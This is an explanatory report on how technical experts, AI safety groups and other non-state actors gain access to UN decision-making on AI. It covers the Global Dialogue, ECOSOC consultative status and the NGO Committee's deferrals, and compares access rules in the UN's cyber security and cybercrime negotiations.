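# How technical experts and AI safety groups get access to UN decisions on AI

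## How people who are not governments take part in UN decisions

Only member states make decisions in the main political bodies of the United Nations (UN). Each of the 193 members has one vote in the General Assembly. Scientists, companies and campaign groups have no vote there, but they can attend some UN meetings, submit papers, speak, and advise the diplomats who vote, all under rules that the states write. Since 2023 the UN has created an advisory body, a scientific panel and an annual conference on artificial intelligence (AI), while separate talks deal with autonomous weapons and cyber security. Each has different rules on outside participation, so an organisation can be admitted to one and excluded from another.

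### How states decide

The Assembly adopts resolutions by vote or by consensus, which in practice means that no state asks for a vote. Most votes need a simple majority, but a list of "important questions" needs two thirds, according to the United Nations' *Action Phase*, a guide to Assembly procedure. Most resolutions pass by consensus, including 247 of the 330 in the 2016–17 session, according to American Model United Nations' *Consensus Building at the United Nations*. The figure is old, but the reason for seeking consensus has not changed. Assembly resolutions are recommendations and are not legally binding. The United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN* explains that wide agreement is therefore the best available assurance that states will act on them.

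In August 2025, the UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), by consensus. The resolution created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The Assembly appointed the experts by vote in February 2026, with 117 countries in favour, 2 against (Paraguay and the United States) and 2 abstaining (Tunisia and Ukraine), according to the UN press record.

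While states are seeking consensus, a single government can hold out for a change of wording, so one delegation may be enough to get a phrase added to a draft or removed from it. In a vote, a delegation that objects to a phrase loses if it has too few allies. Either way, outsiders need a government to argue for their position. Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance*, a guide for campaigners, therefore advises them to share their analysis with national delegations as well as to register for meetings.

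Before a process begins, states settle its modalities, the rules on who may attend, who may speak and who sees the drafts. Resolution 79/325 sets fairly loose ones, opening the Dialogue to governments and "all relevant stakeholders". The UN uses "stakeholder" for any participant that is neither a state nor part of the UN system, so someone has to judge which of them are relevant. Under the resolution, the President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each Dialogue, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who choose the main topics and write the summary. The resolution also limits the Panel and the Dialogue to non-military AI, which leaves weapons to other talks with other modalities.

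### Access, voice and influence

Access, voice and influence are easy to confuse. Access is permission to take part in a process by registering, attending, receiving documents or submitting text. Voice is the chance to be heard or read by the people who decide. Influence is a change in the outcome that would not have happened without the participant.

An imaginary non-profit tests AI models for dangerous capabilities and wants governments to require such tests before a model's release. It has access once it registers for the Global Dialogue in Geneva and the organisers confirm the registration. To speak in a session, it has to apply again, because the United Nations asked stakeholders for separate expressions of interest, "at the level of senior representative or equivalent", by noon New York time on 28 May 2026. It has voice if it gets a slot and ministers are in the room. The co-chairs'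 summary may then mention testing before release. If a dozen governments had asked for the same thing, the sentence would have been there anyway and the group had no influence on it, though it will be tempted to claim credit.

A few stakeholders had much more say than a speaking slot gives. Each of the four thematic discussions had two co-chairs, a member state and a stakeholder, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue. Finlay (2026) writes as one of these co-chairs in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*.

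The UN sets a demanding standard for inclusion, which its FAQ defines as a genuine opportunity to contribute and "to see those contributions reflected in outcomes", beyond having "a place in the room". But a document can reflect a group's view without the group having influenced it, because its writers may already have held that view. The outcome here is the co-chairs' summary, which states do not negotiate and which binds nobody. Global Partners Digital judges that this "reduces its political weight". A group could therefore change the summary without changing what governments do.

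### Five ways of choosing who takes part

The oldest route is standing accreditation. A non-governmental organisation (NGO) applies to the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) for consultative status, which lets it attend many UN meetings without applying to each one. Governments control who gets this status. A committee of states reviews the applications and makes recommendations to ECOSOC, which is also made up of states and makes the final decision.

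Some processes also admit organisations without that status, but show states the list of applicants first. Under a no-objection procedure, any one state can keep an organisation out by objecting to it. This rule has caused the most trouble in negotiations on cyber security. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a set of meeting summaries from the UN's disarmament research institute, lists stakeholder accreditation among the items for the opening day of the July 2026 session, before any discussion of cyber threats.

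An open call followed by appointment instead selects individuals, who serve in their own name. The UN chose the Scientific Panel this way. Anyone with the right expertise could apply, and the United Nations (2026) reports more than 2,600 candidates. The Secretary-General, who heads the UN's staff, drew up a list of 40, and the Assembly appointed them. States made the final decision, but the Secretary-General had already done most of the choosing.

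People outside government could join the Global Dialogue through open registration, but UN officials decided who could attend. Under the rules on the UN registration page, NGOs, universities and companies had to provide a nomination letter on official letterhead, individuals without an organisation could not register, and the organisers had to confirm every request. Written submissions had no such filter, and according to the FAQ, individuals and organisations sent 1,532 of them. An independent researcher could therefore submit a paper but not attend. The co-chairs and their staff decide what to do with the submissions.

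The last route is personal invitation, which involves no application. The UN Security Council, for instance, invites outside experts to speak, usually at the suggestion of the state that holds its presidency that month. Of the five routes, this one admits the fewest people but gives them the most opportunity to be heard, since an invited speaker addresses the members directly, whereas open registration let in more than a thousand organisations that had to share two days.

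### The people concerned

AI safety groups are non-profits whose main concern is severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control over it and its use for catastrophic attacks. The Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, both American, are well-known examples. Digital rights groups are also non-profits, but they approach AI through human rights, equality and development. When the UN was considering new AI institutions, Global Partners Digital and ECNL (2024), two digital rights organisations, called on it to assess their effects on human rights in depth before creating any. A safety group would be more likely to ask whether a new institution could restrain the most capable systems.

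Digital rights groups regularly work on the Dialogue. Global Partners Digital rates the event "partly open", its middle grade, which means that civil society faces medium barriers to taking part. After the Geneva meeting, Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* listed gaps in the discussion and points that deserved a place in the co-chairs' summary. Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports that civil society sent more written submissions than any other stakeholder group.

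University researchers and company experts, who know the technology first-hand, both sit on the Scientific Panel. According to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, its members come from academia, the private sector, civil society, government and international organisations. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. Company experts have knowledge that few others have, but their employers stand to gain or lose from the rules.

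The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) coordinates domain names, and regional registries such as ARIN in North America and APNIC in the Asia-Pacific hand out the numerical addresses that computers use. These bodies, which keep the internet running, have dealt with UN processes for two decades. In UN texts, "the technical community" mainly refers to these bodies.

### Why UN categories fit AI researchers badly

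That label comes from arguments about who should run the internet, not from debates about AI. The Tunis Agenda, adopted at a UN summit in 2005, gave separate roles to states, the private sector, civil society, intergovernmental organisations and international organisations. It also recognised the contribution of "the academic and technical communities within those stakeholder groups". A 2015 UN review went further and listed the technical and academic communities alongside the other groups.

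In June 2023 the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Gill, described a simpler scheme of three groups: governments, the private sector and civil society. He included the technical community, academia and independent scientific expertise, "particularly around AI", in civil society. The heads of ICANN, APNIC and ARIN objected in *The Global Digital Compact* that the technical community "is not part of civil society and it has never been" (Costerton, Wilson and Curran, 2023). They defined it as the organisations with specific roles in the internet's daily technical functioning. The 2015 text supports their case better than the 2005 one, where the word "within" suggests that technical people belong inside the other groups. But the Internet Governance Project, whose members call themselves long-time supporters of ICANN's model, said it was "puzzled" by the complaint.

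The internet bodies kept their separate category in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that states adopted in September 2024. Its passage on internet governance names "technical and academic communities" apart from civil society, wording that the Technical Community Coalition for Multistakeholderism later quoted with approval. In *Decoding Internet Governance Stakeholders, Part 1* (CircleID, 2024), Mark Datysgeld credits the protest with reducing the appetite for change. He may be right, but he holds a post in ICANN's policy structure, and diplomats short of time tend to reuse language they have already agreed, which in this case contained the category. Influence is hard to establish even when, as here, the protest is public and the protesters get the result they wanted.

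The victory did little for AI researchers. Datysgeld's list of the technical community consists of network operators, registries, standards bodies and cyber security teams, and he adds universities and researchers only as actors who "present themselves" as part of it. A person who studies how AI models fail does not operate internet infrastructure, so her category depends on her employer. She belongs to academia at a university, the private sector at an AI company and civil society at a safety non-profit, though her knowledge and perhaps her opinions stay the same. The Dialogue's registration page offered the categories "Government, Private Sector, Academia, and Others".

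Counting participants by category does not show how many understand how advanced AI systems work. An organiser who balances speakers by category may give the civil society place to a digital rights group and the technical place to an internet registry, and believe that both categories are covered. Before the Geneva meeting, a research centre in Delhi and the Global Network Initiative (CCG and GNI, 2026) told the UN that AI governance processes were excluding independent non-profits, academic institutions, researchers and technical experts, a list that spans three UN categories.

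### Timeline

- **October 2023:** the Secretary-General announces a High-level Advisory Body on AI. Its final report, in 2024, recommends a new policy dialogue at the UN.
- **September 2024:** states adopt the Global Digital Compact, which commits them to a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI.
- **26 August 2025:** resolution 79/325 sets the terms for both.
- **February 2026:** the General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Scientific Panel for three years.
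- **6–7 July 2026:** the first Global Dialogue meets in Geneva. The UN counts over 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries; EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. The co-chairs' summary follows in September.
- **3–4 May 2027:** the second Dialogue is due in New York, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and the Republic of Korea as co-chairs.
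- **September 2027:** states are due to review the Global Digital Compact.

The last date, for the review, is less firm than the others. The Compact schedules it only for the Assembly's eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027 and runs for a year. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (November 2026) puts the review in September 2027. Oweke, in *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In*, written before the Geneva meeting, expected it between October 2027 and August 2028.

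More is at stake in 2027 than was in Geneva. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must consult governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, taking stakeholders' contributions into account. The result goes to the review of the Global Digital Compact, which may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue. Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI for a bloc of 134 developing countries, thinks that states could close them down or instead begin work on a legal instrument. The Compact promises "meaningful participation of all stakeholders" in the review, but its procedures are not yet set. The United Nations' *Follow-up and review action 13* schedules consultations on them between September 2026 and September 2027, under co-facilitators appointed by the President of the General Assembly. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could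 Sideline the Global South*, calls the scope of the review a procedural decision "that almost nobody is watching".

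## The committee that grants NGOs standing at the UN

The legal basis of consultative status is Article 71 of the UN Charter, which allows ECOSOC, a council of 54 states, to make "suitable arrangements for consultation" with NGOs on matters within its competence, mainly economic and social ones. The current rules are in ECOSOC resolution 1996/31, *Consultative relationship between the United Nations and non-governmental organizations* (1996).

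Under those rules, the UN's specialised agencies and states that are not members of ECOSOC can take part in its debates without a vote. NGOs have a more limited role. ECOSOC consults them because they have expert knowledge of a subject or represent an important strand of public opinion. So in principle, a small group of AI researchers could apply on the basis of its expertise.

### What each category allows

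ECOSOC grants status in three categories. General status is for large organisations whose work covers most of ECOSOC's agenda and whose members come from many countries. Special status, which new applicants normally get, is for organisations with recognised competence in a few fields. The Roster lists organisations that can make "occasional and useful contributions".

| | General | Special | Roster |
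|---|---|---|---|
| Public meetings of ECOSOC and its commissions | All | All | Those in the NGO's field |
| Written statement to ECOSOC | 2,000 words | 500 words | 500 words, by invitation |
| Written statement to a commission | 2,000 words | 1,500 words | 1,500 words, by invitation |
| Speaking to ECOSOC | One statement, if the NGO Committee recommends it and ECOSOC agrees | The same, but only on subjects that no commission covers | No provision |
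| Consultation with a commission | At the NGO's request | At the NGO's request | At the commission's request |
| Proposing agenda items | Yes | No | No |

If a statement runs over the word limit, the NGO has to supply a summary. Five hundred words leave little room for a technical argument. A commission can also recommend that an NGO with special competence write a study, which has no word limit, but the commission has to take the initiative.

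Status also gives an NGO up to seven annual passes to UN buildings in each of New York, Geneva and Vienna, according to GAJE's *ECOSOC Consultative Status Policies and Guidelines* (2025), the internal rules of an accredited network for justice education. Two of the seven are for the chief executive and the chief administrative officer. For a group that wants to talk to diplomats, the passes may be more useful than the right to submit statements.

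### Where status gives no rights

The resolution covers ECOSOC, its subsidiary bodies and the international conferences that the UN convenes. NGOs with status "shall as a rule be accredited" to those conferences, but their participation "does not entail a negotiating role". For the General Assembly, the resolution provides only for seating and documents at public meetings on economic and social subjects, and only as far as the Secretary-General has the means. On the day it adopted the resolution, ECOSOC (1996) recommended that the Assembly examine how NGOs take part in all areas of UN work. The Assembly still decides on NGO participation separately for each process.

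This is a serious gap for AI. States used the General Assembly to negotiate both the Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325, which created the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue. Consultative status alone gave NGOs no right to attend either negotiation or see the drafts.

### Applying for status

An applicant must have existed for at least two years when the UN Secretariat receives its application, and its work must fall within ECOSOC's field. It needs a headquarters, an executive officer and a democratically adopted constitution, and its members must control its policy by voting or a similar process. Its money should come mainly from affiliates or individual members. If it does not, the organisation "must explain to the satisfaction of the Committee" why. A trade union federation meets these conditions more easily than a research institute funded by a few foundations, as many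 AI safety groups are. The funding rule also gives every Committee member a legitimate reason to ask about an applicant's finances.

Applications close on 1 June for the following year's Committee. The UN's NGO Branch, which prepares the files, gave 1 June 2025 as the deadline for the 2026 Committee in a notice passed on by CoNGO, an umbrella body for NGOs (*Reminder*, 2025). For a national organisation, ECOSOC also consults the home government, and the applicant may respond to what that government says.

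The Committee on NGOs has 19 member states, which ECOSOC elects for four-year terms. It usually meets in New York in January and May. The chair reads out the applicants one by one. In May 2026 the chair proposed spending one minute on each new application and two on each deferred one, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. If no member speaks, the Committee immediately recommends special status. If a member asks a question, the Branch sends it to the NGO, and the application stays pending until the NGO replies.

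If an NGO answers a question quickly, the Committee may return to its application before the session ends, but a member can then ask something else. Applicants can also reply in person, for up to ten minutes each, during an hour the Committee sets aside in the late afternoon. A state can delay an application by asking a single question, without having to object, give reasons or win a vote, and the resolution sets no limit on how many times members may ask.

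The Committee only makes recommendations, and ECOSOC can overrule it. In July 2022 the United States proposed adding six groups that the Committee had blocked for years, including the foundation that runs Wikipedia. Singh (2022) reported for an Indian news agency that India and six other states voted against the proposal, too few to stop it. Overruling the Committee requires a government willing to force a vote among ECOSOC's 54 member states, so it suits a few well-known cases better than a backlog of hundreds.

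### The earliest possible date

A group that registered in September 2024, when states adopted the Global Digital Compact, turns two in September 2026. That is three months after the 2026 deadline, so the group has to apply by 1 June 2027 for the Committee's 2028 sessions. ECOSOC normally acts on the Committee's January recommendations in June. The Findhorn Foundation, a Scottish charity, got its status in June 2026 (East, Clausen and Edwards, *Local Practice, Global Reach*, 2026). If ECOSOC keeps to this calendar, the group can get status in June 2028 at the earliest, three years and nine months after it registered.

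A deferral then delays the decision by either a few weeks or most of a year. If a member asks a question in January 2028 and nobody asks another in May, ECOSOC can decide in July. The United Nations (2026) gave 21–22 July as the date of ECOSOC's decision for the May 2026 session, and ICSD (2025), a consortium for social development, received its status at the end of July 2025. But the Committee may not reach a new application until May, and a question at that point can push the application to the January 2029 session and ECOSOC's decision to June 2029.

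Even without a deferral, the group will have no status at the second Global Dialogue in May 2027, or at the review of the Compact if states hold it in September 2027.

### What happens to deferred applications

The Committee approves most new applicants at their first session, but the rest can wait for years. The International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), an NGO that attends the Committee's meetings, published the January figures in *NGO Committee revokes status for accredited groups through gravely concerning process* (2026) and the May figures in *UN NGO Committee resumed session*.

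| | January 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New applications | 237 | 102 |
| New applications approved | 148 (62%) | 71 (70%) |
| Applications deferred from earlier sessions | 381 | 361 |
| Deferred applications approved | 66 (17%) | 19 (5%) |
| Total approved | 214 of 618 (35%) | 90 of 463 (19%) |

At the closing meeting of the May session, the Committee's vice-chair gave the same total of 90, along with 322 further deferrals and 49 closed files, according to the United Nations (2026) transcript. The Committee closes a file when the applicant stops answering its questions. ISHR found that two of the 49 applicants had applied nearly ten years earlier and had answered questions for more than eight years.

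Over both sessions, 219 of 339 new applications succeeded, or 65%. If a deferred application had January's 17% chance at every session, it would wait about six sessions on average, or three years. At May's 5%, the average would be 19 sessions, or more than nine years. Applications that no state objects to succeed early and contested ones accumulate, so the 5% mostly reflects how hard it is for applications to get past a member determined to block them. The averages therefore don't predict how long any one group will wait.

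ISHR calls the 5% a record low. The overall approval rate has moved less steadily. According to ISHR, it was 38% and 33% in the two sessions of 2023 and 26% in early 2024. The figures in ECOSOC's *Report of the Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations on its 2024 resumed session* (2024) give a rate of 22% for mid-2024. The rate was 35% in January 2026 and then fell to 19%.

States cause some of the delay, but so does the UN's shortage of cash. In January the head of the NGO Branch warned that the office might become unable to support the Committee at all. In May the Branch's officer in charge acknowledged that the number of new applications looked low and described an "increasingly overwhelming volume" of work. The Committee also lost meeting days. On 5 February it adjourned early and dropped the question-and-answer hour, the only chance applicants have to speak to it directly.

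### Who asks the questions

CIVICUS's *The UN NGO Committee*, an analysis by a global alliance of civil society groups, reports that members put 647 questions to applicants in January 2026, and that China, India and Pakistan asked almost half of them. The Committee has 19 members, so three would ask about 16% if all members asked equally. ISHR puts the three countries' share in May at over 50%. Both organisations campaign for easier access, but the UN's own transcripts support their figures. In the first 70 minutes or so of the meeting on 19 May, in the United Nations' *(17th plenary meeting) Committee on Non-Governmental Organizations, 2026 resumed session* (2026), the Committee took up 39 deferred applications. It approved four and put questions to the other 35. China asked 13 of those questions, Türkiye seven, Pakistan three and India two, so China, India and Pakistan together asked 51%.

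The best-known group blocked this way is the International Dalit Solidarity Network, which campaigns against caste discrimination. CIVICUS attributes the network's 15 years of deferrals to persistent obstruction by India. The network got its status in 2022, after campaigners took the case to ECOSOC. It was one of several blocked groups that the full council was due to vote on that December, according to humanrightsdefenders.blog's *ECOSOC plenary to finally break deadlock on recognition of NGOs?* (2022).

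A government outside the Committee can also intervene. In January 2026 the Committee had just recommended for status a Philippine organisation that studies organised crime and had been waiting since January 2018, when the Philippines, which is not a member, alleged that the group had lost its certificate of incorporation. The Committee sent the group another question and deferred the application again.

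The Committee's membership is about to change, though perhaps not by much. In April 2026, ECOSOC chose the 19 members for 2027–2030 from 20 candidates. Pakistan leaves, China and India stay, and Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates join. CIVICUS rates civic space as closed or repressed in 13 of the 19 countries. The new members would consider any application from the group that registered in September 2024.

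### The case for close scrutiny

States that ask many questions say they are protecting the system from abuse. At the opening of the May session, India complained of NGOs that "allow their position to be abused by non accredited elements" and so discredit other NGOs. China said that NGOs must respect the sovereignty and territorial integrity of states, and that it fully assesses each applicant's capacity and qualifications. At the same meeting, the United Kingdom warned that long deferrals could damage confidence in the Committee's work. It said it would ask only whether an organisation is active, independent, harmless and in line with the UN Charter.

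The abuse India describes may well be real. In January Algeria accused CIRAC, a Geneva-based group that works on the African human rights charter, of selling UN passes, and an Italian group, Il Cenacolo, of making politically motivated statements. In May Algeria added that people who had represented CIRAC at the UN were not on the list the group had given the Committee. But Algeria also said that the vast majority of accredited NGOs follow the rules, and that this was the first time in four years it had raised such a case.

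All of this concerns NGOs that already have status, which the Committee deals with under a separate agenda item. An applicant has no passes to lend or sell. On 19 May, members asked for accounts, work plans, project reports, lists of partners and records of attendance at UN meetings. None of the 35 questions that day was about lending accreditation to outsiders.

Some of these requests make sense as due diligence, since accounts and project reports can expose an organisation that exists only on paper, but it is hard to believe that every organisation questioned fits that description. On 29 May China asked the Royal United Services Institute, a long-established British defence think tank, whether it had branches abroad, and asked the Canadian Bar Association which UN meetings it had attended in 2025. It asked the Uyghur Human Rights Project how it was coping with a budget deficit. Twice in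 the two meetings the chair pointed out to China that the application form already covered what it was asking. In one of these cases China cited the delay as a reason for its question, saying that the organisation had applied in 2018 and its membership might have changed in the eight years since.

National rivalries explain only part of the pattern. On 19 May, Armenia questioned two Turkish associations, Türkiye questioned the Armenian Bar Association, and India asked a Pakistani education charity how many schools it had adopted. But China also questioned a Mexican centre for philanthropy, and the United Kingdom and the United States asked for plans and accounts too. On balance, the stated reason explains the scrutiny of accredited NGOs much better than it explains why applicants wait for years.

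The Committee can act quickly. In January it gave CIRAC and Il Cenacolo four days to answer Algeria's allegations, then voted 11 to 4, with one abstention, to recommend suspending CIRAC for a year and withdrawing Il Cenacolo's status. In June 35 other states backed Switzerland's *Joint Statement at the ECOSOC Management Segment* (2026), which objected that neither group had received the clear written reasons required by the 1996 resolution. The statement says such measures were last taken in 2021, although CIVICUS calls the Committee's move unprecedented.

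Reform would need the agreement of the states that benefit from the present system. In an interview with CIVICUS, Maithili Pai of ISHR proposed letting applicants answer questions online and limiting those questions to the criteria in the resolution. She also suggested eventually giving the decision to UN staff or independent experts. China told the Committee in May that states must lead any reform and agree on it by consensus.

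### How AI safety groups get in

Accreditation is public but awkward to look up. When its database had technical problems, ECOSOC referred readers to its *List of non-governmental organizations in consultative status* (2023), which covers NGOs accredited by the end of 2022, and to the Committee's reports for those accredited in 2023 and 2024. Checking whether the Future of Life Institute, the Simon Institute in Geneva, The Future Society, the French centre CeSIA or the campaign group PauseAI has status would mean searching these documents and the later reports for each name. A group's own website may not settle the question. The Future of Life Institute's *United Nations*, a short page on the group's UN work, does not mention consultative status, but this does not show whether the group has it.

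The Future of Life Institute also served as civil society "co-champion" for AI in the Secretary-General's Roadmap for Digital Cooperation. In that role it hosted a consultation on AI and peace in September 2020, according to its *Executive Summary of Disarmament Activities 2020-2022* (2022). The roadmap was the Secretary-General's initiative, so groups can take on this kind of role without going through the NGO Committee, but they need an invitation, which few receive.

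An NGO without status can also apply for accreditation to a single UN conference. Under the 1996 rules, the conference secretariat assesses the application and states have 14 days to comment. The conference's preparatory committee should then decide within 24 hours of taking up the secretariat's recommendation. If it does not, the NGO gets interim accreditation. Delay therefore helps the applicant, unlike in the NGO Committee, where it hurts the applicant. Some processes replace these rules with a no-objection procedure, under which a single state can keep an NGO out.

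An expert may also be able to enter as the representative of an NGO that already has status. The NGO designates its own representatives and has five passes for each city besides the two reserved ones. But the expert then speaks in the NGO's name, and GAJE, for instance, requires its steering committee to approve every statement. The NGO is also supposed to keep to the subjects in which it has special competence.

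The host also takes a risk. In May, India complained about organisations lending positions to outsiders. Algeria has accused CIRAC of speaking on matters beyond its declared expertise, and has accused people linked to four other NGOs of "NGO hopping", or representing different organisations at different sessions. A children's charity that gave its speaking slot to an AI researcher from an unaccredited group could face the same accusations.

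## The cyber security and cybercrime talks

From 2022 to 2024 the UN held two negotiations on computer security at the same time. The Open-ended Working Group (OEWG) of 2021–2025 discussed how states should behave towards each other in cyberspace, while a separate committee drafted a treaty against cybercrime. Several companies and non-profits wanted to take part in both. Any one government could keep them out of the OEWG, but the cybercrime committee's members decided together whether to admit them. Comparing the two talks is therefore a rough test of whether letting technical experts in changes what states write.

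### One objection is enough

The OEWG was open to all UN member states and worked by consensus. Its first dispute was over who else could attend. The chair, Ambassador Burhan Gafoor of Singapore, hoped to settle it within weeks. In December 2021, he wrote to delegations that he would circulate a proposal on 18 January and give them a week to object (Gafoor, 2021). They did not agree on a rule until 22 April 2022 and formally adopted it on 25 July, according to the group's draft progress report (OEWG, 2022).

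Under the rule, organisations without consultative status had to describe their purpose and relevant work. The secretariat then sent their names to all member states. If no state objected, an organisation could attend formal meetings, speak in one session set aside for stakeholders and submit papers for the group's website, as Media Rights Agenda's *3rd Session of UN Working Group on Security and Use of ICTs* explains. A state that objected had to tell the chair but did not have to give a reason. States were asked to object "judiciously, bearing in mind the spirit of inclusivity", but each could interpret this for itself.

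In 2022, 86 organisations applied under this procedure and states blocked 32 of them, or 37%, according to CADE's *Results of the accreditation of stakeholders to the OEWG 2021-2025 raises concerns*. The other 54 joined 17 NGOs with consultative status. Saalman's *Developments in governance of cyberspace and the impact of the war* attributes 27 of the objections to Russia. The other five were probably Ukraine's, since Pytlak's *Cyber Peace & Security Monitor, Vol. 2, No. 7* (2022) reports that Ukraine objected to a small number of groups based in Russia and that Russia made all the other objections.

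Russia blocked organisations including Microsoft and the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, a coalition of about 150 technology companies. It also blocked the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), an association of teams that deal with cyberattacks as they happen. Pytlak points out that a few of the blocked groups are purely technical and do no policy work. The Russian organisations on the list included the antivirus company Kaspersky and MGIMO, a Moscow university that trains diplomats. Ukraine said it considered the groups it blocked to have ties to the Russian government. Russia gave no reasons at the time.

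Blocked organisations could still speak at informal meetings. A member of ELAC (2022), an Oxford research institute, told delegates in her statement how much the institute regretted the veto. In *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, a chapter of a UNIDIR study of the whole process, Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) say that stakeholders' written submissions, side events and informal meetings helped delegations understand the subject. They also say that stakeholder engagement is outside their report's scope, so this is more an impression than a finding. It suggests that stakeholders were heard to some extent, whether or not they had a seat, but it doesn't show that they changed the text.

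### A permanent body keeps the veto

In July 2025 the OEWG agreed on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism, which works in five-year cycles. Stakeholders saw a chance to end the single-state veto. According to Interface's *UN OEWG* (2025), a joint statement by technical bodies, companies and non-profits, 41 states had supported a proposal by Canada and Chile that states settle disputed applications by majority vote if consultations failed.

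States kept the veto but made its use more visible. Under the final rule, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the chair tells all states what she has learned about each objection. She can then consult the governments concerned for up to three months and report to the next plenary, where states may discuss the matter. She can also propose admitting a blocked organisation, but only "if there is consensus to do so", so the objecting state can still keep it out. Objecting states still don't have to give reasons. The joint statement had warned that such consultations were "highly unlikely" to change much.

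The rule was first used in 2026. Organisations could apply from 7 to 30 April, and states had until 20 May to object. The chair, Ambassador Egriselda López of El Salvador, then consulted the eight states that had objected and invited them to talk to the applicants. She told the July plenary that all eight stood by their objections, according to the transcript in the UN's *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

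*Blocking Experts Will Weaken the UN's New Cyber Rules* (Hakmeh and Kaspar, 2026) reports that states had blocked 50 of 92 applicants, and that Russia alone had objected to 43. Hakmeh and Kaspar both work for organisations that were blocked, but the Netherlands gave the same figures in the plenary. The EU (2026) counted only 70 applicants, as did NAIIS (2026), an accredited Russian association that cites the secretariat. The other 22 were probably NGOs with consultative status. If so, states blocked 71% of the applicants without that status, up from 37% in 2022.

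Hakmeh and Kaspar say of the excluded organisations that "most of them operate" the domain under discussion, for example as incident responders or network operators. That may overstate the loss of technical expertise, because the blocked bodies that delegations named in July were mostly policy and law institutes, such as the EU Institute for Security Studies and a cyber law centre at the University of Łódź in Poland. FIRST, ICANN and the Internet Society attended this time. So did MGIMO and Chatham House, a British think tank, both of which had also been on the 2022 list of vetoes. A veto can therefore lapse, but a state can also veto organisations that were previously accredited. According to the United Kingdom, Russia's 43 objections included six organisations that the OEWG had accredited.

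Fourteen accredited organisations spoke in the stakeholder session. They had four minutes each, or just under an hour in total, in a five-day meeting. None was an AI safety group, though several raised AI. According to the UN transcript, Chatham House cited the most advanced AI models as a reason cyber threats are changing, and Access Now, a digital rights group, warned about security flaws in AI tools. MGIMO said it was developing tests for political bias in language models and hoped they could become the basis of a standard.

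### The cybercrime committee lets more people in

The cybercrime treaty began with a 2019 Russian resolution that many democracies opposed, according to an expert on the negotiations in CIVICUS's *The global reach of the UN Convention against Cybercrime*. UN General Assembly resolution 75/282, *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes*, sets out the admission rule. States could object to names on the proposed list of participants, as in the OEWG, but the committee itself made the final decision. Any state that asked had a right to know the general basis of an objection.

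The committee also worked under the Assembly's rules of procedure, which allow votes. When the Assembly adopted the resolution, a delegate who supported it said that "no single delegation will be able to block the consensus", according to the UN press record.

The committee approved its list of outside organisations on 24 February 2022, according to *1st intersessional consultation*, a page by UNODC, the UN crime office that served as the committee's secretariat. Listed organisations could attend the committee's sessions, comment in writing on the draft articles, and apply to speak as panellists at consultations held between sessions. For the third consultation, they had just over a week to apply, from 28 September to 6 October 2022, and the secretariat considered geographical and gender balance when choosing panellists, according to UNODC's *3rd intersessional consultation*.

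Timing was a barrier in this process. In July 2022 a group of digital rights organisations, including the American group Electronic Frontier Foundation, wrote to the committee asking it to reopen accreditation for groups that had missed the initial registration (EFF, 2022).

Organisations that had been through both processes found the committee more open than the OEWG. The Cybersecurity Tech Accord, which was vetoed from the OEWG in 2022, thanked the committee a year later for "such a robust and inclusive process" in its *Submission to the Sixth Session of the Ad Hoc Committee* (2023). The CyberPeace Institute, a non-profit that helps victims of cyberattacks, had also been vetoed and also welcomed the committee's openness. Kaspersky, another vetoed organisation, sent the committee proposals. In an open letter, Global Partners Digital (2025) called the committee's rules a "positive precedent"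 for the meetings of states that will oversee the treaty.

### What happened to the security researchers' request

Security researchers look for weaknesses in other people's computer systems, often without asking first, and report what they find so the owners can fix it. A law against entering a system without permission can therefore make them criminals, even if they do no damage and tell the owner at once. Researchers and their allies wanted the treaty to prevent this.

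There were several proposals for protecting security researchers from prosecution under the cybercrime treaty. Kaspersky asked states to define ethical researchers and protect them. The CyberPeace Institute wanted the researchers' work left out of the treaty's scope, and wanted the offences to require both criminal intent and harm. The EFF asked for an explicit exemption for good-faith research and some investigative journalism, and wanted the offences to require malicious or dishonest intent. The legal scholar Guinchard (2022) argued for a public interest defence, which would let researchers who had committed a prohibited act justify it in court.

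These proposals leave researchers with different amounts of risk. An exemption or an intent requirement should stop many cases before they start, because there is no offence to prosecute. A defence helps only after a prosecutor has brought a case, which a small security team may not be able to afford to fight. But prosecutors have reason to prefer a defence, since a criminal hacker caught inside a system could otherwise claim to be doing research.

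Article 6 of the draft that states discussed in early 2024 made it a crime to access a computer "without right". The EFF warned that authorities could use the phrase against people who find and publish security holes. In February, security researchers sent delegates a letter, which the EFF published, asking for a clearer line between malicious access and good-faith research. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, told Assured (2024) that Article 6 could amount to a ban on any testing without explicit prior approval.

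The letter came when the treaty text was already hard to change. After two years of work, the committee had planned to finish at its session of 29 January to 9 February 2024. When it could not, the chair offered a compromise on articles 3, 5, 17, 24 and 35, according to UNODC. Illegal access was not on that list, which suggests that the researchers' complaint was not among the disputes holding up the treaty. The EFF reported that, before the negotiations ended, states had also provisionally agreed on the full text of the articles on interference with data and with computer systems. Changing those articles would have meant reopening that agreement.

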